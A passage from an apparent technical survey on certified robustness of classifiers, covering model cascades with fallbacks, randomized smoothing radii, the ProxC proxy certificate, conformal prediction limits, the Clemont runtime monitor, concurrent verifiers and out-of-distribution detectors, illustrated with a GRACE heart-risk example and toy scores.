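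Real models rarely overlap in such a helpful way, and Mangal and colleagues warn that improving on the best member can be difficult with realistic data. The networks from the 2018 cascades overlapped too little. An equal vote among the six MNIST networks in the first cascade had a certified robust accuracy of 0.01%. When Mangal and colleagues used a program to set the weights, one network usually received more than 99% of the weight, which made the ensemble equivalent to that network. They then trained three networks separately on all the data, and these overlapped too much. On CIFAR-10 with a permitted change of 2/255, an equal vote had a certified robust accuracy of 43.48%, compared with 46.43% for the best member.

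Voting doesn't help the Coimbra ensemble. The fallback has no check, so its vote is always uncertified, and GRACE's vote must outweigh it for any certificate to be possible. But then the fallback would never affect the result.

It is also hard to ensure that an ensemble's members are sound. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a bug in Leino and colleagues' certification software. If a network gave two classes exactly equal scores, the program could certify the prediction for every ε, even though such an input lies on the decision boundary. An ensemble would treat a vote with this false certificate as one that cannot change.

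### Doubling the radius

A cascade can keep its fixed order if the first model passes a stricter test. Suppose the first model gives the same class everywhere within 2ε of x, and the cascade decides which model to use with a complete check of radius ε. The cascade's answer is then the same everywhere within ε of x. The proof is short:

1. Take any input x′ within ε of x.
2. Every input within ε of x′ is at most ε + ε = 2ε from x.
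3. The first model therefore gives the same class throughout the vicinity of x′, so it is locally robust there.
4. A complete check passes every robust prediction, so the cascade uses the first model at x′, and that model gives the same class as at x.

*Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers that abstain unless their prediction is constant within ε. It proves that such a classifier never abstains within ε of an input where it is robust at 2ε.

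For GRACE, the stricter test doubles every range in the box, so age may vary by 8 years either way instead of 4. The 45-year-old patient fails because the doubled range reaches 53. A 41-year-old patient passes if the other factors still add up to 125 points throughout the doubled box, since ages 33 to 49 earn at most 15 points. GRACE then gives the answer for every patient in the ordinary box, which covers ages 37 to 45.

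Step 4 can fail with an incomplete check, which might reject a robust prediction at x′ and send it to the fallback. But some incomplete checks still work. The certificate of Leino and colleagues passes if the top class leads every other class by more than ε × K, where K limits how quickly that lead can shrink. If the lead at x is more than 2ε × K, it stays above ε × K everywhere within ε of x, so the check passes there too.

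The stricter check certifies fewer predictions. In the toy score from the first section, a check with ε = 1 passes 64% of the square of possible inputs, while one with ε = 2 passes only 36%. Inputs that pass only the ordinary check don't have to go to the fallback. The system can use the ordinary check to choose the model and the stricter one to decide whether to tell the doctor that the ensemble's answer is stable.

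The argument doesn't extend to later models, because even when the second model is robust at an input, the first can pass its check at a nearby input and give a different answer. In the example with boundaries at 10 and 14, the second model is robust at 10.8 even with a radius of 2, because 12.8 is below 14. The cascade's answer still changes at 11, where the first model's answer is used instead. To rule this out, the system would have to verify that, everywhere in the vicinity of x, the first model either fails its check or gives the same answer as the second.

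Agreement between the models is enough to establish the second condition. Suppose every model in a cascade gives the same class at x, and the last model is certified there. If an earlier model passes its check at some x′ within ε of x, its certificate at x′ also covers x, so it gives the same class at both points. If no earlier model passes at x′, the last model answers, and its certificate at x covers x′. Either way, the cascade gives the same class at x′ as at x. This rule needs only the ordinary radius, but the system has to run every model, and the last model needs a sound check.

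In the numerical example, the agreement rule certifies "low" for every input below 10, and the doubled radius certifies "high" for every input of 12 or more. The cascade is robust at exactly these inputs.

Blum and colleagues prove a guarantee for a whole cascade, but only on average over inputs. Suppose a training method produces models that are robust at 2ε on at least 10% of the inputs they are trained for and wrong on at most 0.5%. Each new model trains on the inputs where no earlier model was robust. After 30 rounds, with high probability, fewer than 10% of inputs have a change within ε that leads to a wrong answer. The result assumes that the true class never changes within ε. The theorem does not identify which inputs are unsafe, so it cannot certify an individual prediction.

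### Certifying the choice of model

The doubled radius works because it guarantees that the check keeps choosing the same model. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, certify that choice directly. Their selector chooses between two image classifiers, one with certificates and one that is more accurate but has none. The selector and the certified classifier both use randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an input. This gives each a radius within which its output stays the same.

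If the selector chooses the certified classifier, the system's certified radius is the smaller of the selector's radius and the classifier's. For example, if the selector's radius is 0.4 and the classifier's is 1.0, an input 0.7 away might go to the accurate classifier instead, so the certificate extends only to 0.4. If the selector chooses the accurate classifier, the system returns that classifier's answer without a certificate. When the selector's output doesn't clearly favor either classifier, the system answers only if both classifiers agree.

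On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the accurate classifier alone was right on 83.4% of images. The certified classifier was right on 57.2%, and on 42.2% it was right with a radius of at least 1. One setting of the combined system was right on 80.0%, with 28.2% certified at that radius, about two thirds of the certified classifier's share.

Similar arguments now appear for mixtures of experts, which are networks with a router that sends each input to some of several sub-networks, or experts. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) considers a router that blends the experts' outputs, with weight aᵢ on expert i. If the input moves by a distance d, the blended output changes by at most

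(r₁M₁ + a₁L₁ + r₂M₂ + a₂L₂ + …) × d.

Here Lᵢ is the fastest rate at which expert i's output can change, rᵢ is the fastest rate at which its weight can change, and Mᵢ is the expert's largest possible output. Robust experts have a small Lᵢ, but the total can still be large if the router changes its weights quickly. A cascade is the extreme case because its weights jump between 0 and 1, so no finite rᵢ exists.

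*CertMoE* (2026) deals with language models whose routers pick only a few experts. Requiring exactly the same experts after every small change would be very strict, so the method first certifies that the router's choices stay within a slightly larger pool. It then certifies that the output of the sub-network made up of that pool doesn't change.

### Treating the ensemble as one classifier

A more direct solution is to ignore the members' certificates and check the ensemble's own answer. A program can easily do this for the Coimbra ensemble. For each of the 2,079 combinations in the narrow box, it adds up the points, as described earlier, to see whether GRACE would pass its check, runs the fallback if it wouldn't, and compares the result with the answer for the real patient. Facts that only the fallback uses, such as smoking, stay fixed. This check is both sound and complete for the ensemble.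 Adding up the points also avoids running Spin for each combination, which would take about a minute per patient at 0.03 seconds a run.

Neural networks have too many inputs for such a search, so recent work applies randomized smoothing to the whole ensemble. *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) trains five networks with different amounts of noise and combines their outputs. One version gives more weight to networks with higher certified accuracy. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the whole ensemble on every copy, and takes the most frequent answer. If it can establish with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, that this answer has a probability above one half, it calculates a radius within which the answer cannot change. Otherwise it abstains.

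The certificate covers the smoothed ensemble's answer for changes to the input whose combined size is within that radius. It does not cover the five networks separately, or the ensemble's answer to a single copy of the input. Because the sampling includes the voting step, the certificate applies directly to the ensemble and does not have to be derived from certificates for its members.

On CIFAR-10 with the lowest noise level, the best version was correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 for 51% of images, compared with 37% for a single smoothed network and 46% for SWEEN, an earlier smoothed ensemble. At a radius of 1 and the highest noise level, the best version reached 20% and the single network 11%, but the extra noise reduced the ensemble's accuracy on unaltered images to 47%. The ensemble took about five times as long as one network to classify 10,000 images. *Reconcile Certified Robustness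 and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) also derives a radius for a majority vote as a whole.

Some certificates for ensembles concern changes to the training labels rather than the input. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many labels somebody could falsify without changing the ensemble's prediction for a given input. Such a certificate could help a hospital that doubts its records, but it doesn't cover an inaccurate blood pressure reading in the input.

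A cascade can also be a series of verifiers for one model. In *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), a verifier that needs little compute checks a prediction first, and verifiers that need more run only if it can't certify the prediction. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) does this separately for each rival class and certifies the prediction only if the verifiers rule out every rival. These cascades are sound if their verifiers are, because the same model always answers and a proof by any of the verifiers is enough.

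### When a false certificate does harm

The theorem is irrelevant if only average accuracy matters. Martins measured sensitivity and specificity from the ensemble's actual predictions, so those figures don't depend on any certificate. The first MNIST cascade classified 96.62% of unaltered digits correctly, even though small changes could make it misclassify most of them. A deliberate search found those changes, and ordinary variation in handwriting might seldom produce them.

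False certificates are dangerous when an adversary is trying to fool the classifier. A spammer can keep altering a message until it gets through, and needs only one nearby input that works, so even a rare failure can be exploited reliably. The certificate is supposed to rule out such attacks, so a security team that trusted it might leave out other defences.

Drifting measurements can cause trouble without an attacker. Suppose a monitor uses the cascade with boundaries at 10 and 14, and a sensor's reading wavers between 10.8 and 11.2. The answer will keep switching between "low" and "high", and the cascade will certify each answer as robust. An engineer who relied on the certificates would look for a fault in the sensor, when the cause is the handover between the two models.

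A heart patient's readings also drift. A doctor using the Coimbra ensemble might see a "Confident" label and decide not to repeat a blood pressure measurement. That would be reasonable if the doctor were using GRACE alone, because no reading within the box would change GRACE's label. But with a slightly different reading, the ensemble could use the fallback instead and produce the opposite label.

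## How strong a guarantee can each live prediction have, and what does it cost?

A certificate covers the inputs close to the one the system received, but that input may already be wrong. A nurse may have misread a gauge, or an attacker may have altered an image before it reached the classifier. The certificate is still useful if the error is small, because it then usually covers the true input too. Suppose GRACE receives a blood pressure of 121 when the patient's true pressure is 119. The box around the recorded value runs from 118 to 124, so it includes the true value. If GRACE gives one label throughout the box, it would have given the true value the same label.

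Let x̃ be the received input and x the unknown true input, at most ε away from x̃. If the classifier F is constant within ε of x̃, then F(x) = F(x̃), and we can establish this without knowing x.

If errors can go only one way, the check must search in the opposite direction. When a faulty gauge reads up to 5 points too high and never too low, for example, the check must cover pressures from the reading down to 5 points below it. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* calls the set that the check must cover the "inverse ball". If a spammer can insert words into a message, this set contains every message that results from deleting words.

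The label can still be wrong, because GRACE might misclassify the patient even with a perfect measurement.

### Three prices for one certificate

Spin needs about 0.03 seconds to check a GRACE prediction. Neural networks are harder, and the available methods differ in both strength and cost.

An exact verifier gives the strongest guarantee, since it either proves that the predicted class is constant throughout the input's vicinity or finds a counterexample. Its running time is hard to predict, and widening the vicinity increased the running time of Reluplex (2017) from seconds to hours. Tools have improved since then, but the 2026 verification competition still allowed minutes per problem. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations (the outputs of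 single neurons). Even networks of that size had to be trained in a way that limited what they could learn.

Engineers can instead design the network to limit how quickly its class scores change as the input changes, as Leino and colleagues do, so the run that produces the prediction also produces the certificate. Such a certificate is as good as an exact proof, but it is available for fewer predictions, and the limit tends to reduce accuracy. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reports that LipNeXt, a 2026 network of this kind, gave a correct and certified answer for 41.2% of ImageNet photographs. A similar network from 2023 did so for 35.0%.

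The vicinity in that test was small, with a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Within that radius, an attacker could change one colour value by 36 of its 255 brightness levels, or change all of the roughly 150,000 values in a photograph equally, by less than a tenth of a level each.

Randomized smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of the input that some of the ensembles in the previous section use, works with any classifier. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it can even certify a model available only through an online service. However, it has to run the model hundreds or thousands of times for each input.

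### How noise produces a radius

Smoothing turns a classifier f with two classes, A and B, into a new classifier, g. For an input x, g returns the class that f gives most often to noisy copies of x. Each feature of a copy receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that f puts a noisy copy of x in class A, and suppose p is above one half, so g(x) = A.

An attacker now moves the input by δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and some copies may cross from A into B. Cohen and colleagues proved which classifier loses class A fastest, among all those that give A to a share p of the original copies. It has a straight boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. The rest of the derivation needs only one dimension:

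1. Measure positions along the direction of the move, with x at 0. The noisy copies form a bell curve with its centre at 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. The worst-case classifier gives A to everything below some point t. A share p of the copies lies below t, so t = σΦ⁻¹(p). Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal function, turns a share back into a position.
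3. After a move of length ‖δ‖, the centre of the bell curve is at ‖δ‖, and the share of copies still below t is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).
4. That share exceeds one half as long as the centre is below t. The answer of g therefore cannot change while

‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.8, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 0.84 and the radius is about 0.42. If the attacker moves the input by 0.2, at least 67% of the copies are still classified as A. If the attacker moves it by 0.42, that share may fall to half.

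If engineers know only p about f, they cannot prove a larger radius, because f might be the worst-case classifier. The formula is exact for the toy risk score at the start because its boundary is straight. With σ = 0.5, about 76% of the noisy copies of patient B, at (5, 4.5), score below 10. The formula then gives a radius of 0.35, which is B's straight-line distance from the boundary.

For a neural network, nobody can calculate p exactly, so the system estimates it by sampling and uses a cautious lower limit. Suppose 80 of 100 noisy copies fall in class A. Then p is above about 0.65 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of only 0.20. If the share is still 80% after 1,950 copies, the limit rises to 0.77 and the radius to 0.37. Even a unanimous vote supports a radius of at most 0.75 with 100 copies and 1.35 with 1,950.

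Many inputs need far fewer samples. With the same noise and confidence, 14 unanimous copies would be enough to certify a radius of 0.14, while a closer vote can need thousands. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) therefore fits the number of samples to each input instead of cutting it equally for all. Stopping as soon as the result looks good would raise the risk of a false certificate, because each extra check is another chance to issue one, so the system needs a stopping rule that accounts for repeated checks.

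The certificate also applies to g rather than f, and g's predictions depend on classifying noisy inputs. In the ImageNet tests of Cohen and colleagues, more noise allowed larger certified radii but reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1. Their best classifier for a radius of 0.5 was correct and certified on 49% of photographs, and their best for a radius of 3 on 12%.

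The time this takes depends on the model and the hardware. If each run takes 10 milliseconds, 2,000 runs in sequence take 20 seconds. A graphics processor can run many copies at once, which shortens the wait without reducing the total computation.

### One run in place of 1,950

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* introduces ProxC (short for "proxy certificate"), which avoids most of these runs by giving up the guarantee for each input. In the paper's main comparison, ordinary smoothing runs the network 2,000 times per image, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. ProxC keeps the 50 but replaces the 1,950 with a single run on another noisy copy of the image, and approves the label if its score in that run is above a threshold.

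A high score on one noisy copy proves nothing about the rest of the vicinity, so the check's reliability depends on the threshold for approval. To set it, engineers collect a few hundred unlabelled images of the kind they expect in operation and run the full smoothing certificate on each. Approving an image that smoothing certifies is safe, so they count only the approvals of images it doesn't certify, and choose the lowest threshold that keeps this count within a limit.

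The limit has to allow for attacks, because the calibration images are unaltered but attackers may alter the images in operation. By the smoothing formula, with σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, an attacker can raise a 2.7% probability of approval to at most 5%. Engineers who want to keep false approvals below 5% therefore calibrate to 2.7%. With 499 calibration images, the threshold may let through up to 12 that smoothing did not certify.

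The resulting guarantee is marginal. If many future images are each altered in the most harmful way within the radius, ProxC will on average approve a changed label for at most 5% of them. Smoothing gives a pointwise guarantee, meaning that each certificate holds for its own image, apart from a small chance (0.1% in these tests) that an unlucky sample makes the certificate wrong.

The table gives ImageNet results at a radius of 0.14. LipNeXt is a different network from the one in the other rows, so comparisons with it are rough.

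| Method | Guarantee | Approved | Approved and correct | Model runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | pointwise | 70.06% | 56.08% | 2,000 |
| LipNeXt | pointwise | – | 41.2% | 1 |
| ProxC alone | marginal | 56.11% | 48.53% | 51 |
| ProxC, then smoothing | marginal | 72.35% | – | 829 on average |

On its own, ProxC approves about four fifths as many images as smoothing. The paper's main figure, a 1,950-fold saving in computation, counts only the certification step. Including the 50 runs used for the label, the saving is about 39-fold.

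In fallback mode, smoothing runs only when ProxC rejects an image. The label comes from the same model either way, so this mode avoids the handover problem of the cascades in the previous section. It approves 2.29% more images than smoothing alone, but the paper counts these as false approvals because smoothing did not certify them. Some may still be stable, since smoothing can fail to certify a stable image.

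The fallback mode's average of 829 runs may be slightly too low. It is based on ProxC rejecting 39.9% of images, but an approval rate of 56.11% implies a rejection rate of 43.9%. That would raise the average to about 907 runs and reduce the saving from a factor of 2.4 to 2.2.

ProxC becomes less useful as the radius grows. At a radius of 0.5, it approves 29% of images, compared with 55% for smoothing, and the fallback mode saves only about a quarter of the runs. At 0.75 it approves nothing, because the calibration limit there is about 0.08% and the method always adds one imaginary error to the count as a precaution. With 500 calibration images, that one error amounts to 0.2%, so no threshold can meet the limit.

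### What an average can hide

The 5% limit is on false approvals as a share of all images, not just the approved ones. If ProxC approved 56% of images and false approvals reached that limit, about one approval in eleven would be false. The measured rate was about one in 25.

False approvals can also be more common for some classes than for others. On CIFAR-10, with a radius of 0.12, about 6% of approvals were false overall, but the rate was 12% for photographs of cats and deer and under 4% for ships. A user who submits only pictures of deer gets a much weaker guarantee than the average suggests. Engineers could set a threshold for each class, but they would need more calibration images.

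An attacker can exploit this unevenness, because ProxC's guarantee covers an attacker who alters every image but not one who chooses which images arrive. For example, a spammer who finds one falsely approved message can send it ten thousand times. The guarantee also stops holding if the kind of images coming in changes, until engineers recalibrate. ProxC is better suited to tasks such as auditing a large collection of images, where an occasional false approval does little harm, than to a decision about one patient.

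### Guarantees about the true outcome

ProxC sets its threshold with a variant of conformal prediction, a family of methods that give error guarantees for any model. The basic method also covers whether the prediction matches the true outcome, which robustness certificates do not.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who tells patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. A model predicts a single number, and the doctor wants a range that will contain the true result for 95% of patients. One version, split conformal prediction, works as follows (the numbers are made up):

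1. Fit the model to part of the data and hold back 99 patients.
2. For each of the 99, calculate the size of the model's error.
3. Sort the errors and take the 95th smallest, say 6 points.
4. If the model predicts a drop of 12 points for a new patient, give the range 6 to 18.

This works if the new patient and the 99 held-back patients are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If we add the new patient's error to the list, it is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so there is a 95% chance that it falls in the first 95 and is no larger than 6. The model doesn't have to be good, but a bad model makes large errors and therefore gives wide ranges.

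For a classifier, the method gives a set of classes instead of a range. A risk score might return "low", "high", or "low or high", and the last amounts to abstaining.

The 95% is again an average across patients. Barber and colleagues point out that the doctor's ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for everyone else. In the Coimbra data, 427 of the 460 patients had no heart attack and survived the month. A system that always returned "low" would be right for 93% of patients, which meets a 90% target, but wrong for all 33 who had a heart attack or died. A hospital could calibrate separately on patients who had one of these events, but to guarantee 99% for that group, it would need at least 99 such patients in the calibration data.

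### Why no method can do this for each patient

Patients would prefer a 95% guarantee for people exactly like them. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no method can give this guarantee without assumptions about the data, unless its answers are useless. In Barber and colleagues' restatement, the predicted ranges must be infinitely long on average at almost every input whose exact values do not recur.

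When features vary continuously, no earlier patient had exactly the new patient's values. Without further assumptions, outcomes at those values could differ completely from outcomes at nearby values. A method that must be right 95% of the time at every point therefore has to allow for every possible outcome. A classifier held to the same requirement would have to output "low or high" almost every time.

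A robustness certificate can hold for a single prediction because it describes the model's output rather than the patient's outcome. A verifier can run GRACE on any hypothetical patient, even though that patient has no outcome to observe.

Several assumptions or concessions weaken the limit. The most obvious concession, which achieves little, is for the doctor to ask for, say, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients, however the group is defined. All the errors could fall in one such group, so the overall error rate can be no higher than 5% of a tenth, or 0.5%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method does essentially better than giving every patient a very wide 99.5% range.

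Naming the groups in advance helps. A patient mainly wants the guarantee to hold among similar patients, not in arbitrary groups. Barber and colleagues adapt split conformal prediction to groups of similar patients, such as all those within a given distance of some point. The required width of the ranges depends on how complicated the collection of groups is. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) also seeks a guarantee between one that holds on average and one that holds for each individual.

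Statisticians can also assume that outcomes change smoothly between similar patients. Data from these patients then inform the prediction for a new one, and coverage for individuals approaches the target as the dataset grows. But the assumption may be false, and even if it holds, it doesn't guarantee coverage for a dataset of any particular size.

The theorem doesn't apply to exact input values that recur. GRACE's inputs are whole numbers, categories and a creatinine level in steps of 0.1, so a hospital could in principle collect many patients with identical inputs. But even the coarse grid that Martins checked has 5.7 million combinations, and the Coimbra data cover only 460 people.

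### Comparing a prediction with earlier ones

Some checks need neither a proof nor a calibration set. Clemont, a tool from Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, stores every input that a model has received, together with the model's answer. When a new input x arrives and gets the answer z, Clemont searches for stored pairs (x′, z′) such that

d(x, x′) ≤ ε but z′ differs from z by more than an allowed amount.

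For a classifier, any change of class can count as a difference. If Clemont finds such pairs, it raises an alarm and lists them for a person to examine.

This test is weaker than Martins's check. A GRACE prediction fails Martins's check if any possible patient in the box would get a different label, but it triggers Clemont only if such a patient has already appeared. Clemont could accept the prediction for a 48-year-old and raise the alarm months later, when a similar 50-year-old gets a different label and the hospital may have already treated the first patient. Alarms should also become more common as the history grows, because every useful classifier has a boundary and more pairs of similar patients will fall on opposite sides of it.

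An alarm from Clemont proves that the model is not globally robust, but the absence of an alarm shows only that the model has treated similar inputs alike so far. Clemont needs no access to the model, so it can monitor an entire ensemble. In the previous section's example, a sensor reading fluctuates between 10.8 and 11.2 while a cascade certifies both of its contradictory answers. With ε = 1, Clemont would raise an alarm at the first switch.

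The main computational burden is searching a history that keeps growing. The simplest method compares each new input with every stored one. This took about 4 milliseconds per image for 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, while for 10,000 ImageNet photographs it took 0.26 seconds per image and 64 gigabytes of memory. For long histories of inputs with few features, Clemont can divide each feature's range into intervals of width ε. Two inputs within ε of each other on every feature must fall in the same or adjacent intervals, so a quick lookup leaves only a few stored inputs to compare exactly. Gupta and colleagues tested their methods on up to 10.5 million decisions.

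Gupta and colleagues also compared the weakest and strongest models from a public robustness benchmark on sequences that included deliberately altered images. On CIFAR-10, the weakest model triggered alarms on 0.95% of images and the strongest on 0.20%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the rates were nearly the same, at 0.34% and 0.32%. Treating similar people similarly is also a common definition of fairness, so they ran Clemont on models that predict reoffending. One ordinary model triggered alarms for 55% of people, and a counterpart trained for fairness still triggered them for 41%.

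None of these tests covers a missing input, such as a laboratory result that arrives late. Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026) address this case for models that use tabular data in *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates*. Their program replaces the features that matter most to a prediction with neutral values, one group after another, and records when the label changes. They call this record a certificate, but it is the result of a repeatable stress test and, as they state, not a formal guarantee. When reviewers could examine only 20% of cases, ranking predictions by the test results found 89% of the confident but fragile ones, while ranking by confidence or a related score found 32% to 37%. The comparison somewhat favours their method because they also defined "fragile" by hiding or disturbing features, though in other ways.

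### Forcing the output to obey a rule

A system can also correct an answer instead of only flagging it. *Generalization Analysis on Learning with a Concurrent Verifier* (Nishino, Nakamura and Yasuda, 2022) studies a verifier that checks each input and output against a stated requirement. If the model's answer satisfies the requirement, the verifier releases it. Otherwise, the verifier substitutes an answer that does, such as the allowed class with the highest score. With K classes, this takes at most K checks per input.

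For example, GRACE appears to break Martins's rule that every patient aged 50 or older with ST-segment deviation and markers of heart damage is high risk. A concurrent verifier would change any low-risk label for such a patient to "high risk", so the combined system would obey the rule for every patient without any proof about GRACE. This pointwise guarantee takes very little computation, but it covers only the rule, which may be wrong.

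Nishino and colleagues study how adding such a verifier after training affects the error rate. The verifier creates a new error only if the model was right and the rule forbids the right answer. The error rate can therefore rise by at most the share of cases in which the rule forbids the right answer. If doctors would disagree with the rule for 2% of patients, enforcing it adds at most two percentage points. A rule that never forbids the right answer adds no errors, because the verifier then changes only wrong answers.

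Their main theorem gives conditions under which the trained model is still nearly the best choice once the verifier is added. If some model of the same type can classify every case perfectly, and the trained model has an error rate of at most ε (here a small error rate, not a distance), then the trained model's error rate with the verifier is within ε of the best that any model of that type could achieve with the same verifier.

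If no model of that type is perfect, this can fail even when the rule is always true. Suppose developers can choose between two risk scores. The first is wrong about 10 patients in 100, and the rule covers none of those 10. The second is wrong about 12, and all 12 errors break the rule. Developers who don't yet know the rule will choose the first score because it makes fewer errors. The verifier won't correct any of those 10 errors, but it would have corrected all 12 of the second score's.

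Heart attacks are partly a matter of chance, so medical risk scores belong to this less favourable case. Developers can instead apply the rule during training, so that they compare the models as they will behave with the verifier. Nishino and colleagues prove that several standard upper limits on the gap between training error and error on new cases stay the same under any rule applied this way. But finding the best model may take more computation, and developers have to know the rule before they train.

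## What if the input is unlike the training data?

An input unlike anything in the training data can pass a robustness check, and a typing mistake can produce such an input. Suppose a nurse enters the toy risk score's second measurement as 30 instead of 3.0, so a patient with the values (3, 3) is recorded as (3, 30). The patient's true score is 6, which is low risk, but the recorded score is 33, far above the threshold of 10. Further errors of up to 11.5 in each measurement would leave the label at "high risk", so the prediction easily passes a check with ε = 1.

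The classifier's confidence doesn't reveal the mistake either. Logistic regression can turn the score into a probability:

P(high risk) = 1 / (1 + e^−(x₁ + x₂ − 10)).

Given the true measurements, the model is 98.2% confident that the patient is low risk. Given the mistyped ones, it predicts high risk with even more confidence, at a probability within about one ten-billionth of 1.

In a linear model like this one, confidence rises with distance from the boundary, so the check with ε = 1 passes only predictions with at least about 88% confidence. Confidence can keep rising as an input moves further from the training data. A ReLU network also becomes linear far enough out along any straight line, so its confidence usually rises there too.

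Proofs of robustness have the same gap because they usually cover neighbourhoods of known data points. Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) point out in *Monitizer* that such proofs may show that a road-sign classifier can handle noise or rain, but not a billboard with an elephant on it.

### Conditions, data and model

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort run-time monitors by the kind of problem they detect:

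- An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the system is working in the conditions for which engineers designed it.
- An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data.
- An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks the model's internal values or output for signs that its prediction is wrong.

Their example is a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The design domain includes distances of up to 3 nautical miles, directions within 4 degrees of the approach path, and clear daylight. The following invented cases show how each monitor could raise an alarm alone:

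| Situation | Network's answer | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft is 3.5 nautical miles away, but the picture looks ordinary | right | ODD |
| The aircraft is on course in clear daylight, but pale ground makes the picture brighter than almost any in training | right | OOD |
| The aircraft is on course and the picture looks ordinary, but the network marks a nearby road as the runway | wrong | OMS |

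The monitors also need different information. The ODD monitor can apply fixed rules to position data from other sensors, which makes it the easiest to verify. The OOD monitor can compare properties such as brightness with their usual range in the training pictures. The OMS monitor, unlike the other two, has to run the network. It raises the third alarm only if the network's internal values differ from those the network produces when it finds a runway correctly.

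A fallback classifier is most useful after an OMS alarm, because each model has its own scope and the fallback may correctly classify an input that the first model gets wrong. An OOD alarm is a weaker reason to switch if both models were trained on the same data, since the input is then unlike what either was trained on. After an ODD alarm, the input is outside the conditions the engineers designed for, so their design gives no reason to rely on either model.

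This use of "OOD" is narrower than usual. Most published OOD detectors use a network's internal values or outputs, so Dario and colleagues class them as OMS monitors. An alarm from such a detector may mean that the input is strange or that the network has misinterpreted an ordinary one. Below, "OOD detector" has its usual, broader meaning.

### Five ways to score an input

An OOD detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. Two patients show how the main detectors differ. Patient E has the values (7.5, 6.5) and patient F has (10, 4). Both have a risk score of 14, and all four values are within the permitted range of 0 to 10.

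Suppose the training data form two bell-shaped groups of equal size, with low-risk patients centred on (3, 3) and high-risk patients on (7, 7). Within each group, the two measurements tend to be close. Their difference has a standard deviation of 1, and their sum has a standard deviation of √8, or about 2.8. The logistic formula above is exactly right for such data. Patient E's measurements are ordinary, but F's differ by 6, which almost never happens in the training data.

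**Maximum softmax probability** is the network's confidence, the largest number the softmax step produces. An input with a low value counts as unfamiliar. Both patients get 0.982, so this detector can't separate them.

**The energy score** uses the same class scores without turning them into probabilities. If fᵢ(x) is the network's score for class i, *MM++* (2026) writes it as

T × log(e^(f₁(x)/T) + … + e^(fₙ(x)/T)).

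T is a setting, often 1, and low energy scores again count as unfamiliar. Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so the pairs (8, 4) and (2, −2) both give a confidence of 0.982, but their energy scores are 8.02 and 2.02. The energy score therefore helps when a network gives unfamiliar images low scores for every class. In the toy model, we can set the low-risk class's score to 0 and the high-risk class's to x₁ + x₂ − 10. Both patients then have an energy score of 4.02.

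**Mahalanobis distance** compares the input's features with those of the training data. In a neural network, the features h(x) are usually the values in the last layer before the class scores. In the toy model, they are simply the two measurements. The method has three steps:

1. Calculate the average features of each class, μᵢ.
2. Calculate a matrix Σ that records how much the features vary within a class and how they vary together.
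3. For a new input, find the smallest distance to any class average, where the distance is √((h(x) − μᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μᵢ)).

The matrix makes a deviation count for more in a direction where the training data vary little. For the toy data, the squared distance simplifies to

(s − sᵢ)² / 8 + d²,

where s is the sum of the measurements, d is their difference, and sᵢ is 6 for the low-risk centre and 14 for the high-risk one. Patient E's squared distance from the high-risk centre is 0 + 1, so the distance is 1. Patient F's is 0 + 36, so the distance is 6. Only about 1% of patients would be more than 3 from the centre of their own class.

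**Nearest-neighbour distance** makes no assumption about the shape of the data. The detector stores the features of the training inputs and measures the distance from a new input to the k-th closest of them. Suppose k is 2, the stored high-risk patients are (6, 7), (7, 6) and (8, 8), and the low-risk patients are much further away. The distance is then 1.6 for patient E and 4.5 for patient F.

**Box monitors** record the lowest and highest value that each neuron reaches on the training data for a class, and raise an alarm if a new input produces a value outside that range. The three stored patients give a box from 6 to 8 on each measurement, which contains E but not F. A large box can have corners that contain no training data, so some versions divide the data into clusters and put a smaller box around each.

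| Detector | E (7.5, 6.5) | F (10, 4) | Typing mistake (3, 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.982 | 0.982 | almost 1 |
| Energy score | 4.02 | 4.02 | 23.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1 | 6 | 27.8 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 1.6 | 4.5 | 23.2 |
| Box | inside | outside | outside |

The first two detectors rate the typing mistake as the most familiar of the three inputs. The other three detectors reject both the typing mistake and patient F.

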